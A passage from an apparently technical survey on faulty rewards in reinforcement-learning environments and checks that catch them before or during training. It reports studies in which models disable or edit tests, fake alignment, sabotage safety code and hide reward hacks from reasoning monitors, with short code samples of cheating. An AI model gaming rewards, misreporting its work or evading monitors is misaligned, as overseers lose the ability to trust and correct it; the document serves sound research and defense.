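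That is probably only part of the explanation. An untrained model with 235 billion parameters completed laps in Boat Race and earned a visible reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. Even a model that had tried both would have little reason to prefer laps. In Absent Supervisor, the forbidden path earns more visible reward when nobody is watching. Exploration helps a model find behaviour that earns more reward, so it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

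The prompts in these worlds named no goal, so the gap lies between the reward and the designers' wishes, and there was no task statement for the reward to contradict. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, give the model a clear statement. It must combine several numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. Training pays for passing the test in whatever form the model leaves it, while the researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem. With an invented problem, an honest solution and two ways of cheating look like this:

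```
numbers = [2, 4, 8]; target = 24; expr = "(8 - 2) * 4"    # solves the problem
numbers = [2, 4, 8]; target = 14; expr = "2 + 4 + 8"      # changes the target
function test(expr, numbers, target):  return true        # disables the test
```

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the training with models that hadn't cheated, but first fine-tuned them to imitate examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They used the 15,599 examples that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes edited the files when it couldn't find a solution.

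This small share was enough to change what some models learned from the same reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated before, cheated on 96% of problems by the end of training. Llama 3.1-8B still almost never cheated, and Llama 3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts. But in a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, Llama 3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three cases, and it got there sooner when the share of cheats was higher.

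The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen model almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without the examples always changed the target. In both experiments, cheating replaced honest work, and some models stopped producing correct solutions they could find before.

Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without fixing the faulty reward function. The model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems.

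### When a mismatch does little harm

That last result illustrates that a mismatch does little harm when the model rarely or never reaches it. If a model finds a loophole in one attempt in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will include the loophole. But this protection can disappear quickly. If one attempt in a group exploits the loophole and the other seven fail, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, so each discovery makes the next more likely. Rarity also depends on the model and its earlier training, so an environment that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

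A mismatch is also harmless under GRPO if it changes every reward in a group by the same amount. But a small error that changes the differences between those rewards can reverse an update, as the capped sum did in the parcel task.

Random errors also do limited damage. Suppose a verifier accepts correct work with probability t and wrong work with probability f, and its errors are independent across attempts. On average, correct work then earns t − f more than wrong work. If 15% of verdicts are flipped at random, the difference is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the training signal is weaker but still favors correct work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites experiments in which errors at this rate did little damage, and a theoretical result that wrong answers become more common only if t − f is negative.

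But an average error rate can hide errors that aren't random. A verifier with f = 0.15 might accept any wrong answer 15% of the time, or it might accept one kind of wrong answer every time and reject all the others. In the second case, t − f is zero at best for the accepted kind, and the model can learn to produce such answers. The same study cites experiments in which training stalled or collapsed when researchers injected systematic errors of this sort into arithmetic tasks.

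The leaky MBPP tests were systematic too, since they accepted the same wrong program every time, so something else must explain why they did so little harm. The most likely reason is that each gap rewarded a mistake in a single exercise, and making that mistake didn't help with the next. In Countdown-Code, disabling the test works on every problem, is easier than the arithmetic, and can earn reward where an honest attempt would fail. This explanation comes from comparing studies that used different models and tasks, and no experiment has yet varied only how widely a loophole applies.

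If this is right, the effect on a model depends heavily on whether the environment generator repeats the same mistake. A single fault in a template, such as credit for the starting state, could teach the model the same habit across a thousand tasks, whereas a thousand tasks with unrelated gaps may teach it very little.

### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The models saw up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model looked for solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of such cheats rose from 3% before training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

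Editing the test file worked in training, but on HumanEval the models wrote answers to match the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards rather than a single technique. The figures depend on the judging model, whose agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial (kappa of 0.60 to 0.81).

In the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its prompt, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety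 research. Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that three measures reduced the problem. These were preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. With inoculation, the model still cheated in training but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the harm comes partly from how the model interprets its behaviour. A model may learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules if it cheats against its instructions, but not if it has permission.

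*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a later paper, notes that the wrong programs in its experiment read as honest attempts, so they lack the cheating that seems to drive the wider misbehaviour, but it didn't test for that misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also told their model about the cheats in advance, so it's unclear how often a model would learn to use them without being told. Such knowledge can enter training data unintentionally, though, as the cheats in the o4-mini examples show.

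Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting too, instructing the model to exploit the loophole during training and removing the instruction afterwards. This nearly eliminated cheating at test time, but the model solved fewer problems honestly early in training and only partly recovered. A prompt that forbade editing the test also stopped most of the cheating, but the stricter version reduced honest success to zero.

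A penalty for detected cheating worked better, and honest success kept improving throughout training. The largest penalty cut the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Cheating is easier to detect here than in most real environments, because a model can't cheat without editing one of the files, and comparing them before and after the attempt reveals the edit.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Each version was told which number to output and given a hint that the grader would reward an odd number instead. The late version followed the hint more often, even when the hint was in a deliberately obscure programming language. It ignored the hint when the field containing it was called "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It still sometimes followed the hint when told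 that doing so would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning.

The released version of o3 followed the hint less often. Commenters on the study disagree about whether later safety training removed the tendency or partly taught the model to recognise tests. The study doesn't show that faulty rewards caused the tendency. Correct rewards might produce it too, because a model that works out what the grader rewards has an advantage whenever the instructions are unclear.

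### Effects on the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to catch reward hacking. A mismatched reward can make the reasoning less informative. For example, if the reward depends on the reasoning itself, a model can raise its score by not mentioning the shortcuts it takes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run that put such pressure on the model's reasoning and didn't contribute to any released model. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,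 which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

These figures imply that the model hacked more, rather than only hiding hacks it would have carried out anyway. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

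A model's reasoning can become misleading even if the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a maximum number of words, but the model was rewarded only for exceeding it. In another, the model had to score two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it had to write correct code but was rewarded for passing some tests and failing others.

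By the end of training, an average of 87% of outputs were hacks, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A second language model that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt explain that the models reason about what the prompt asks, while training changes what they do.

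These rewards were far more perverse than a typical programming error, so the 18% may not apply to ordinary mismatches. But the effect didn't require an open contradiction. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the hacks became harder to detect in two of the three models and easier in the third.

Yan and Hewitt made the models' reasoning more informative without knowing the fault in the reward in advance. They showed a language model earlier attempts with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. Then they repeated the training from the start with this description in half of the prompts. The models began to write openly in their reasoning about the rewarded behaviour, for example that they needed to produce buggy code, and the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward,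 especially when the task was to score two answers.

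## Which checks catch a mismatch before training?

Developers can find many mismatches before training by running the reward function on attempts whose correct score they already know. Monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal reward hacking only once the model has trained on the faulty reward. The checks available before training differ mainly in which attempts they score and where the correct score comes from.

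### The start and the finish

The easiest check is to score the untouched environment and a reference solution. *UI-Mate* requires the first to score 0 and the second to score 1 on every generated task. The first condition catches credit for the starting state, such as the 0.5 that an empty cart earned for containing no onions. The second catches verifiers that reject the reference solution, and wrong totals such as the 1.7 produced by summing tiers.

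Some legitimate tasks, such as the τ²-bench tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, can't meet both conditions if the verifier reads only the database. A pipeline that enforces both conditions has to drop these tasks or also check the agent's messages.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, apply the two conditions to tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. One AI agent, the generator, writes a script that creates the starting state and another that creates the finished state. A second AI agent, the discriminator, writes the reward function. The pipeline accepts a task only if it meets five conditions:

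1. The script for the starting state runs without an error.
2. The script for the finished state runs without an error.
3. The finished state scores exactly 1.
4. The starting state scores exactly 0.
5. The reward function contains none of six forbidden patterns.

The forbidden patterns are mostly ways of awarding points without checking the work, for example:

```
score = score + 0.5                               # "assume the chart is correct"
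if exists("report.xlsx"):  score = score + 0.5    # an empty file would do
```

The first line would also fail the fourth condition, because it gives the starting state a reward of 0.5. The second line can satisfy both endpoint conditions if the report doesn't exist at the start, so catching it requires the scan of the code.

If a condition fails, the discriminator reports the problem and the generator revises its scripts, for at most five rounds. Wang and colleagues split the work because an agent that builds the finished state and also writes the reward tends to check for its own construction steps. In a spreadsheet task, it might look for the exact formula it inserted and reject a different formula that gives the same result. The discriminator therefore can't open the generator's scripts or working folder. It reads the task statement and inspects the two finished environments through a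 read-only interface.

This separation is incomplete. Both agents read the same guide to each application, so a mistake in the guide can end up in both programs. The discriminator also sees the finished state and could copy one of its accidental details into the reward function. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that overly loose checks can still go undetected.

Later filters rejected about 4,400 (12%) of the roughly 36,500 tasks that had met all five conditions. Some of these tasks were too easy or impossible to complete, so this isn't a count of wrong rewards, but it gives an idea of how many defects the endpoint conditions miss.

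### Runs of known quality

The endpoint conditions don't test scores between 0 and 1. To test those, a developer needs runs of intermediate quality and a way to determine the score each should get.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, get this knowledge from mathematics. They start with a decision problem that ordinary software can solve, such as how much stock to order each day. Only after solving it do they have a language model write an environment around it, with a story, a database and tools. The solver supplies the profit u\* of the best plan and the profit u₀ of a simple default plan. A run with profit u then earns this reward, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

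(u − u₀) / (u\* − u₀)

In one environment, the agent orders three components for a warehouse over six days. A shared truck carries up to six units a day and costs 37.69 each day the agent uses it. The default plan makes a profit of 22.74 and the best plan makes 45.01, so a run that makes 33.88, halfway between them, earns a reward of 0.50.

Before accepting an environment, the system runs the best plan through the generated code and compares the profit with the solver's figure. If the code charged for the truck once per product instead of once per day, the best plan would earn less than 45.01 if it ordered several products together. Where it can, the system also runs the default plan, which relies on the visible and possibly misleading forecasts, and an idle policy that commits to nothing.

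Shen and colleagues later audited 80 accepted environments by running all three policies twice in each. None of the 480 runs crashed, every repeated run gave the same result, and no run exceeded the solver's optimum. But these environments had already passed a similar test, so the audit mainly confirms that their behaviour is repeatable. A small trial with a weaker language model as the builder is better evidence of what the test catches. That model produced 22 of 30 requested environments, and one of the 22 failed to reproduce the optimum. All 30 from a stronger model passed.

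The replay works for only eight of the eleven problem types. Negotiation isn't among them, although it is one of the three types used for training. The test also checks the code only against the mathematics, not against the instructions that the agent reads. If the instructions gave the truck's capacity as eight units and the code allowed six, all three policies would still earn the expected profits.

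Software can compute the optimum for few tasks, but many tasks have runs whose correct score is known. The parcel statement sets a score of 0.5 for an agent that opens the gate and goes no further. The capped sum returns 0.7 for that run, so scoring it is enough to reveal the mismatch.

### Pairs of runs with a known relation

Even when nobody knows the correct score of a run, it can be clear how the scores of two runs should relate. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such relations to test two-player games written by a language model. The model writes the functions that decide which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code then gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, so the model can't get the reward arithmetic wrong, but its functions can still name the wrong winner.

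Most of the tests play two copies of a game from the same random seed with corresponding moves. They include these requirements:

- Renaming the symbols on the board must leave every result the same.
- Changing a rule must change at least one result.
- Replacing the opponent's hidden cards must not change what the player sees before the cards are revealed.

Another test plays single games and checks that the rewards sum to zero, the game ends, and an illegal move brings a penalty.

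The same idea would expose the confusion over "forward" in the generated walking robots. If the robot's body turns but its path through the world stays the same, its reward for progress shouldn't change. The faulty line would change the reward because it used velocity relative to the body.

One faulty trading game, in which each player had private values for several resources, passed all these tests. Every available trade made at least one side worse off, so players that tried to maximise their score never traded, and every game ended in a draw. Random play missed the fault because random players accept bad trades. Li and colleagues added a test in which score-maximising players must average at least half a trade per game and produce a winner in at least a quarter of games.

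None of these tests checks whether the program implements the game its rules describe. To check this, a model from a different family writes a second version of the program from the same rules, without seeing the first. The system plays both versions with the same moves and rejects the game if any result differs.

Li and colleagues planted 30 defects in three games to measure what the tests catch. The table shows how many defects the replay tests (including the one with score-maximising players) and the second implementation each caught.

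| Planted defect | Number | Replay tests | Second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser swapped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewards don't sum to zero | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Game never ends | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Move labels corrupted | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Opponent's hidden information visible | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rule change has no effect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No trade worth making | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result depends on the symbols used | 3 | 3 | 0 |
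| Total | 30 | 27 | 20 |

Together the tests caught all 30 planted defects, but the researchers had designed the tests to find those kinds of defect. The first row is the most informative. If the code swaps winner and loser everywhere, the rewards still sum to zero and every relation between paired runs still holds, so only a comparison with an independent reading of the rules reveals the error.

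The second implementation can also reveal ambiguity. It led to the rejection of only one generated game. One version of that game offered 30 actions and the other 31, and the researchers traced the difference to unclear rules. A second version of the parcel task could likewise reveal the ambiguity in "drop" if one of the test runs included a fall from shoulder height into the bay.

Li and colleagues also read ten accepted games alongside their rules. Eight matched exactly. One added an ending that the rules had left open, and another rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. They suggest that a stronger second model would be more likely to expose such deviations, but the comparison used only 60 replays per game. If replays hit the rounding error at the same rate, 60 replays would have only about a 3.5% chance of exposing it, even if the second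 version didn't round. More replays might therefore help as much as a better model.

### A stronger and a weaker model

A reward function should normally give better agents higher scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues' environment generator, *AutoEnv*, has GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 play each environment. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, they consider the reward close to random and discard the environment. Of 100 environments, about 87 reached this test and 65 passed.

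This check needs no reference solution or known score, and it can catch large errors. It would reveal the error in the parcel code, which gives a reward of 0.2 for every step the agent holds the parcel, because a weak agent that gets stuck holding the parcel scores higher than a competent one that delivers it.

Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one would miss the capped sum, because an agent that delivers still earns more than one that stops at the gate. The check also fails when the stronger model is better at exploiting the fault. In the Absent Supervisor world, where the reward can favour a forbidden path, the larger trained model still earned more, so the comparison would not have caught the fault. The check can also discard good environments, since a weaker model may happen to be better at a particular game. Zhang and colleagues list imperfect reliability verification among their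 limitations.

*AutoEnv* also estimates the highest reward possible on each level, and agents sometimes exceed the estimate. Zhang and colleagues explain that the estimate is approximate, so a score above it may reflect a good strategy. Where the maximum is exact, as in the parcel task, any higher score proves that the code is wrong.

### Searching for wrong answers that pass

The reference solution and the untouched start cover only one correct result and one wrong result out of many. *UI-Mate* therefore adds two kinds of probe. A hard negative is a successful final state altered to be wrong but still plausible, which the verifier should reject. An alternative positive is a different but legitimate result, which the verifier should accept. In the parcel task, a hard negative could be an agent that stands in the bay still holding the parcel, and an alternative positive could be a parcel put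 down in another corner of the bay.

The hard negatives resemble the damaged solutions in *Veritas*. The alternative positives test for the opposite error, rejecting correct work, which verifiers written by language models make more often. *UI-Mate* also breaks down the verifier's verdict by requirement, so a failed probe shows which check is responsible.

Fuzzing tests a verifier by automatically generating large numbers of awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for mathematics answers, tool calls and short programs. For each task, the system alters a known answer in standard ways. The altered answer might state two contradictory results, repeat a field in a tool call, or print a function's expected output without computing it. Each altered answer goes to the verifier under test and to a stricter reference verifier. Answers that only the verifier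 under test accepts are possible exploits.

Ray first tried this on simple verifiers with deliberate bugs, such as a mathematics checker that accepts the first number anywhere in the response. These verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. One small parsing shortcut can therefore make a verifier accept a large share of wrong answers. The figures don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because the bugs and the wrong answers came from the same study.

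The study then added safeguards one at a time, which shows where the gaps were:

| Verifier | Safeguard added | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Require a marked final answer | 83% → 23% |
| Mathematics | Reject contradictory answers | 23% → 23% |
| Mathematics | Compare numbers strictly | 23% → 0% |
| Tool calls | Check the argument values | 75% → 37% |
| Programs | Ignore printed output | 55% → 26% |
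| Programs | Add hidden tests | 26% → 0% |

Ray also tested how easily an optimiser would find the gaps, using a simple search instead of training a language model. The search kept the answer templates with the highest reward and varied them. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct by the stricter standard. With the strict verifier, the average reward and the share of correct answers were both 0.76.

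Existing software gave less dramatic results. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all from one category in which the correct value appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Accepting them is a mismatch only if the task statement requires the answer to be marked. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A program that crashed on every input would get the same result, so a fuzzing report needs to count parsing failures separately.

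Fuzzing compares the verifier under test with a reference verifier, so it misses any fault the two share. It also can't find a loophole that doesn't resemble any of its categories of altered answers. The main tests for tool calls and programs contained no correct answers, so they couldn't reveal a verifier that was too strict.

### Review by other models

All the checks so far run the code or scan it for fixed patterns. A reviewer can instead read the task statement, the solution and the verifier together and look for mismatches between them, including ones that no test run would trigger.

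Comparing the verifier's checks with the information given to the agent is the only practical way to find some hidden requirements. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) generate command-line tasks by extending the solution of an existing task, then updating the verifier and the statement to match. They accept a new task only if its reference solution passes the verifier and if every requirement the verifier checks is either in the statement or inferable from the files the agent can see. Running the reference solution can't test the second condition, because the verifier is written to match that solution, which can therefore pass even when a requirement is unstated.

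That condition becomes more important as the tasks grow. Over 15 rounds, the median solution grew from 67 to 374 lines, while the instructions became only 1.4 times as long. Under the strictest criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell from 72% on the original tasks to 4% in the last round. Harder work would cause this decline, but so would hidden requirements, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone. Accepted tasks are also the starting point for later rounds, so a mismatch that the checks miss can spread to the tasks built from them.

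*CUA-GYM* uses several language models from different developers to review each task. Each model receives the task statement, the starting and finished states, and the reward function, then votes to keep the task, change its wording or reject it. This stage removed about 3,100 tasks that had met all five earlier conditions, for reasons that included wrong rewards and unclear instructions. When most reviewers vote to change the wording, the pipeline adopts the rewritten statement from the most confident of them. This can remove an ambiguity, but it can also create a new mismatch because the reward function was written for the old wording.

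In the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times. The reward function and a model judge both score the attempts. The judge uses the final screenshot and a checklist derived from the task statement. If the two average scores differ too much, the pipeline returns the task for repair. If both scores are always 0, the task is probably unsolvable and the pipeline removes it. This stage and the removal of trivial tasks together rejected another 1,278 tasks.

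The code and the judge can disagree without either score being wrong, because the judge gives only 0 or 1 while the code gives partial credit. For example, an attempt may get 0.7 from the code and 0 from the judge. The trial attempts also cover only what Claude happens to do. If Claude tries to complete the tasks honestly, it may never use a loophole that another model would discover in training.

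The study *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* combines automatic checks with model reviewers to repair whole websites. It began with 500 websites generated by language models, with 6,842 tasks in total and an average of 12.4 defects per site. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Some links led nowhere, two pages could give different details for the same product, and some tasks needed a button that didn't exist. Missing controls and steps were less common than other defects but the most likely to make a task impossible.

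In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, ordinary code first checks that every page is reachable, that links work and that the pages match the database. Language models then look for implausible content, contradictions between pages and tasks that can't be completed. When several reviewers report the same defect, the system combines their confidence in a weighted average:

confidence = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

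Here cⱼ is reviewer j's confidence and wⱼ is that reviewer's reliability. Both sums include only the reviewers who reported the defect, so if one reviewer reports it with confidence 0.9 and the other four don't, the result is still 0.9. This makes sense when each reviewer specialises in a different kind of defect, but it gives little protection against one reviewer's false alarm, which could lead the system to "repair" something that was correct. The vote in *CUA-GYM*, by contrast, also counts the reviewers who see no problem.

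The system repairs the most serious defects first, considering which other defects depend on them, and then checks the site again. Repairs raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Agents trained in the repaired sites also performed better, including on three outside benchmarks.

Most of these defects were in the simulated world, not in the reward. A task that nobody can complete may have a correct reward function that always returns 0. The feasibility test also has the same weakness as a reference solution, because it looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies the task's coded success condition. If that condition is too lenient, it is easier to satisfy, and the task is more likely to pass.

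### The checks applied to the parcel task

The table lists faults a programmer could introduce into the parcel task. The second and third columns give the scores from an endpoint test, and the remaining columns describe a run that exposes each fault.

| Fault | Untouched start | Delivery | Run that exposes it | Correct result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers added up | 0 | 1.7 | Deliver the parcel | 1.0 | 1.7 |
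| 0.2 for every step of holding | 0 | 4.8 | Deliver the parcel on step 20 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Tiers added up and capped at 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Open the gate, then hold the parcel until time runs out | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Expired time scored as failure | 0 | 1.0 | Open the gate, then hold the parcel until time runs out | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full reward on entering the bay | 0 | 1.0 | Enter the bay and keep holding the parcel | 0.5 | 1.0 |
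| Breakage line missing | 0 | 1.0 | Open the gate, then drop the parcel | 0 | 0.5 |
| Breakage scores 0 but doesn't end the episode | 0 | 1.0 | Drop the parcel on step 10 | 0, ends on step 10 | 0, ends on step 50 |
| Gate already open in some levels | 0 in other levels | 1.0 | Do nothing in a level with an open gate | 0 | 0.5 |

The endpoint test catches only the first two faults, unless it happens to include a level with an open gate. Catching the others requires a run that stops partway or fails on purpose. For the episode that continues after breakage, the test must also check when the episode ended, because both versions return a score of 0.

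A test can miss the open gate if it samples too few levels. If 2% of levels start with the gate open, a test of 20 random levels has a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and a test of 100 has an 87% chance. Scoring an idle run takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to do it on every level, including those the generator creates during training.

A test can catch a fault only if the fault changes the result of a run that the test scores. The statement is therefore a good guide to choosing runs, with at least one for each rule. Six runs would cover every fault in the table except the open gate: do nothing, pick up the parcel and wait, open the gate and wait, enter the bay and wait, drop the parcel beyond the gate, and deliver it.

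### When one model writes the test as well

Someone still has to decide that these six runs should score 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1.0. Suppose a language model wrote the parcel statement but later read "you score 0" as meaning that dropping the parcel earns no more points. It might then write code that lets the agent keep the 0.5 it had already earned, and a test that checks for a score of 0.5 on the run where the parcel is dropped. The code would pass the test, and a review by the same model may well miss the mistake.

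More tests from the same source don't help when that source has misread the task statement. The expected results need to come from a source that doesn't share the misunderstanding. The separation of roles in *CUA-GYM* prevents copying, but both roles can still misread the statement in the same way. Even the models from different families in *GAMESMITH* can make the same mistake.

People may help most by reviewing the task statement. In *AutoEnv*, people reviewed and edited 25 of the 100 descriptions before the system wrote any code. Among environments that reached the comparison of the two models, about 87% of those built from reviewed descriptions passed, against 70% of those built from unreviewed ones. The sample is small, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the overall improvement mainly to fewer inconsistent rules. For the parcel task, a person would only have to read one short paragraph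 and write down six scores, which would apply to every level that starts with a closed gate.

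## Can training runs reveal a wrong reward, and can it then be repaired?

A few test runs can miss a fault in the reward, but training scores thousands of attempts, so the fault is much more likely to show up. The usual warning sign is a high reward with a low success rate. If the parcel code gives a reward of 0.2 for every step the agent holds the parcel, an agent can learn to stand still holding it, collect about 10 per episode and never deliver anything. The average reward in the training log looks excellent, and only a count of delivered parcels reveals the problem.

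This comparison needs a success measure that doesn't depend on the reward. If the programmer had defined success as a total reward of at least 1, the log would show a success rate of 100%. The measure can be right even when the reward is wrong, because developers often add rewards for progress when success is too rare to learn from, and the error can be in those added rewards.

### Reward flooding

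Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used this warning sign to debug reward code written by a language model. Most of their experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and the environment records whether it got there. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote functions that reward progress towards the goal, and the researchers trained agents on them with PPO.

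Their audit of the generated functions found two common faults. One is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. The other is a misunderstanding of the environment, such as reading action 0 as a direction when it means "turn left", or using data fields that don't exist. Misunderstandings were the main problem in the grid worlds, and flooding in the simulated robots. Less often, the extra reward was too small to guide the agent.

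One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. It learned to walk in circles, which earned a high total reward, and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues train an agent for a trial period of 500 episodes and then check three conditions:

| Warning | Average reward | Success rate | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
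| Extra reward too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Learning has stalled | Any | Between 10% and 70% | Over 1,000 episodes, with a gain of less than 5 points |

At 0.02 per step, 26 steps forward exceed the first threshold. The third warning can't appear in a 500-episode trial.

If the success rate in the trial is below 95%, Haiku rewrites the reward function, using its previous code, the average reward, the success rate, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults to avoid. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes, so behaviour learned from the faulty versions doesn't carry over.

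In one documented run, Haiku's first reward function gave one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, the same fault as in the parcel code. The trial agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. Haiku then removed the per-step reward and rewarded the agent for reaching new parts of the grid, which raised success to 67%. Larger one-time rewards raised it to 78%. The final version replaced the exploration rewards with a penalty for standing still, and success reached 99% in full training.

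None of these three trials would have triggered a warning under the thresholds in the table, because the success rate was always above 20%. Haiku probably removed the per-step reward because the fixed list included an instruction not to use one.

### What the diagnosis adds

The controlled experiments support the same conclusion. The table shows average success rates over ten runs. KeyCorridor is a harder task in which the agent has to navigate a corridor.

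| Reward used in training | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Haiku's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Rewritten using the two numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Rewritten using the numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Rewritten using the numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

When Haiku saw only the numbers, a second attempt helped little on DoorKey and not at all on KeyCorridor. The fixed list made the largest difference, adding 59 points on KeyCorridor. The warnings about the particular run added another 10 and 16 points, but these gains could be due to chance. Longer training doesn't explain the results either, because agents trained without added reward for as many episodes as the whole repair procedure uses reached only 4.7% and 12.9%.

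In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues included general advice against repeated rewards and a full description of the environment in the first prompt, then compared each initial reward function with its repaired version. After repair, Haiku's success rate rose from 79.2% to 94.6% on DoorKey but fell from 52.1% to 46.5% on KeyCorridor. With Claude Opus 5, repair raised success on KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro already succeeded 99.5% of the time on DoorKey, so there was almost nothing to repair. None of the six comparisons (three models on two tasks) was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of repair by warning the model about common faults before it writes any code.

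The warnings can also be false alarms. In a smaller test with three runs per setting, switching off the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, and the researchers suspect the warning had prompted harmful rewrites. But switching off the warning about stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could never appear. Chance can evidently produce differences this large, so the test is weak evidence about either warning.

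### Tasks without a success flag

The diagnosis fails on simulated robots that learn to run or hop. These tasks have no success condition, so the software records every episode as unsuccessful. The average reward is around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared in every round, and Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty check with one that compares the two halves of the trial. It triggers a warning if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but brought no clear improvement. A hopping robot trained with the repaired diagnosis reached a return of 472, while one trained for longer on the environment's standard reward reached 882.

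The new check also can't replace a success measure. In the faulty parcel code, the return rises steadily as the agent learns to stand still, so a check on the trend would not detect the fault.

### Success that departs from the instruction

An independent success flag often covers only part of the task statement. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated humanoid robot that must walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The benchmark counts the task as a success if the package arrives. With reward code from Eureka, the earlier system that improves rewards using training statistics, the robot threw the package to the goal, which a success rate can't distinguish from pushing it there.

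The Reward Design Agent uses videos instead. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, and the system trains a robot on each. GPT-5 then scores every subtask from 0 to 1 based on videos of the robot's attempts and explains each score. The system keeps the best function, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code. This continues for five rounds.

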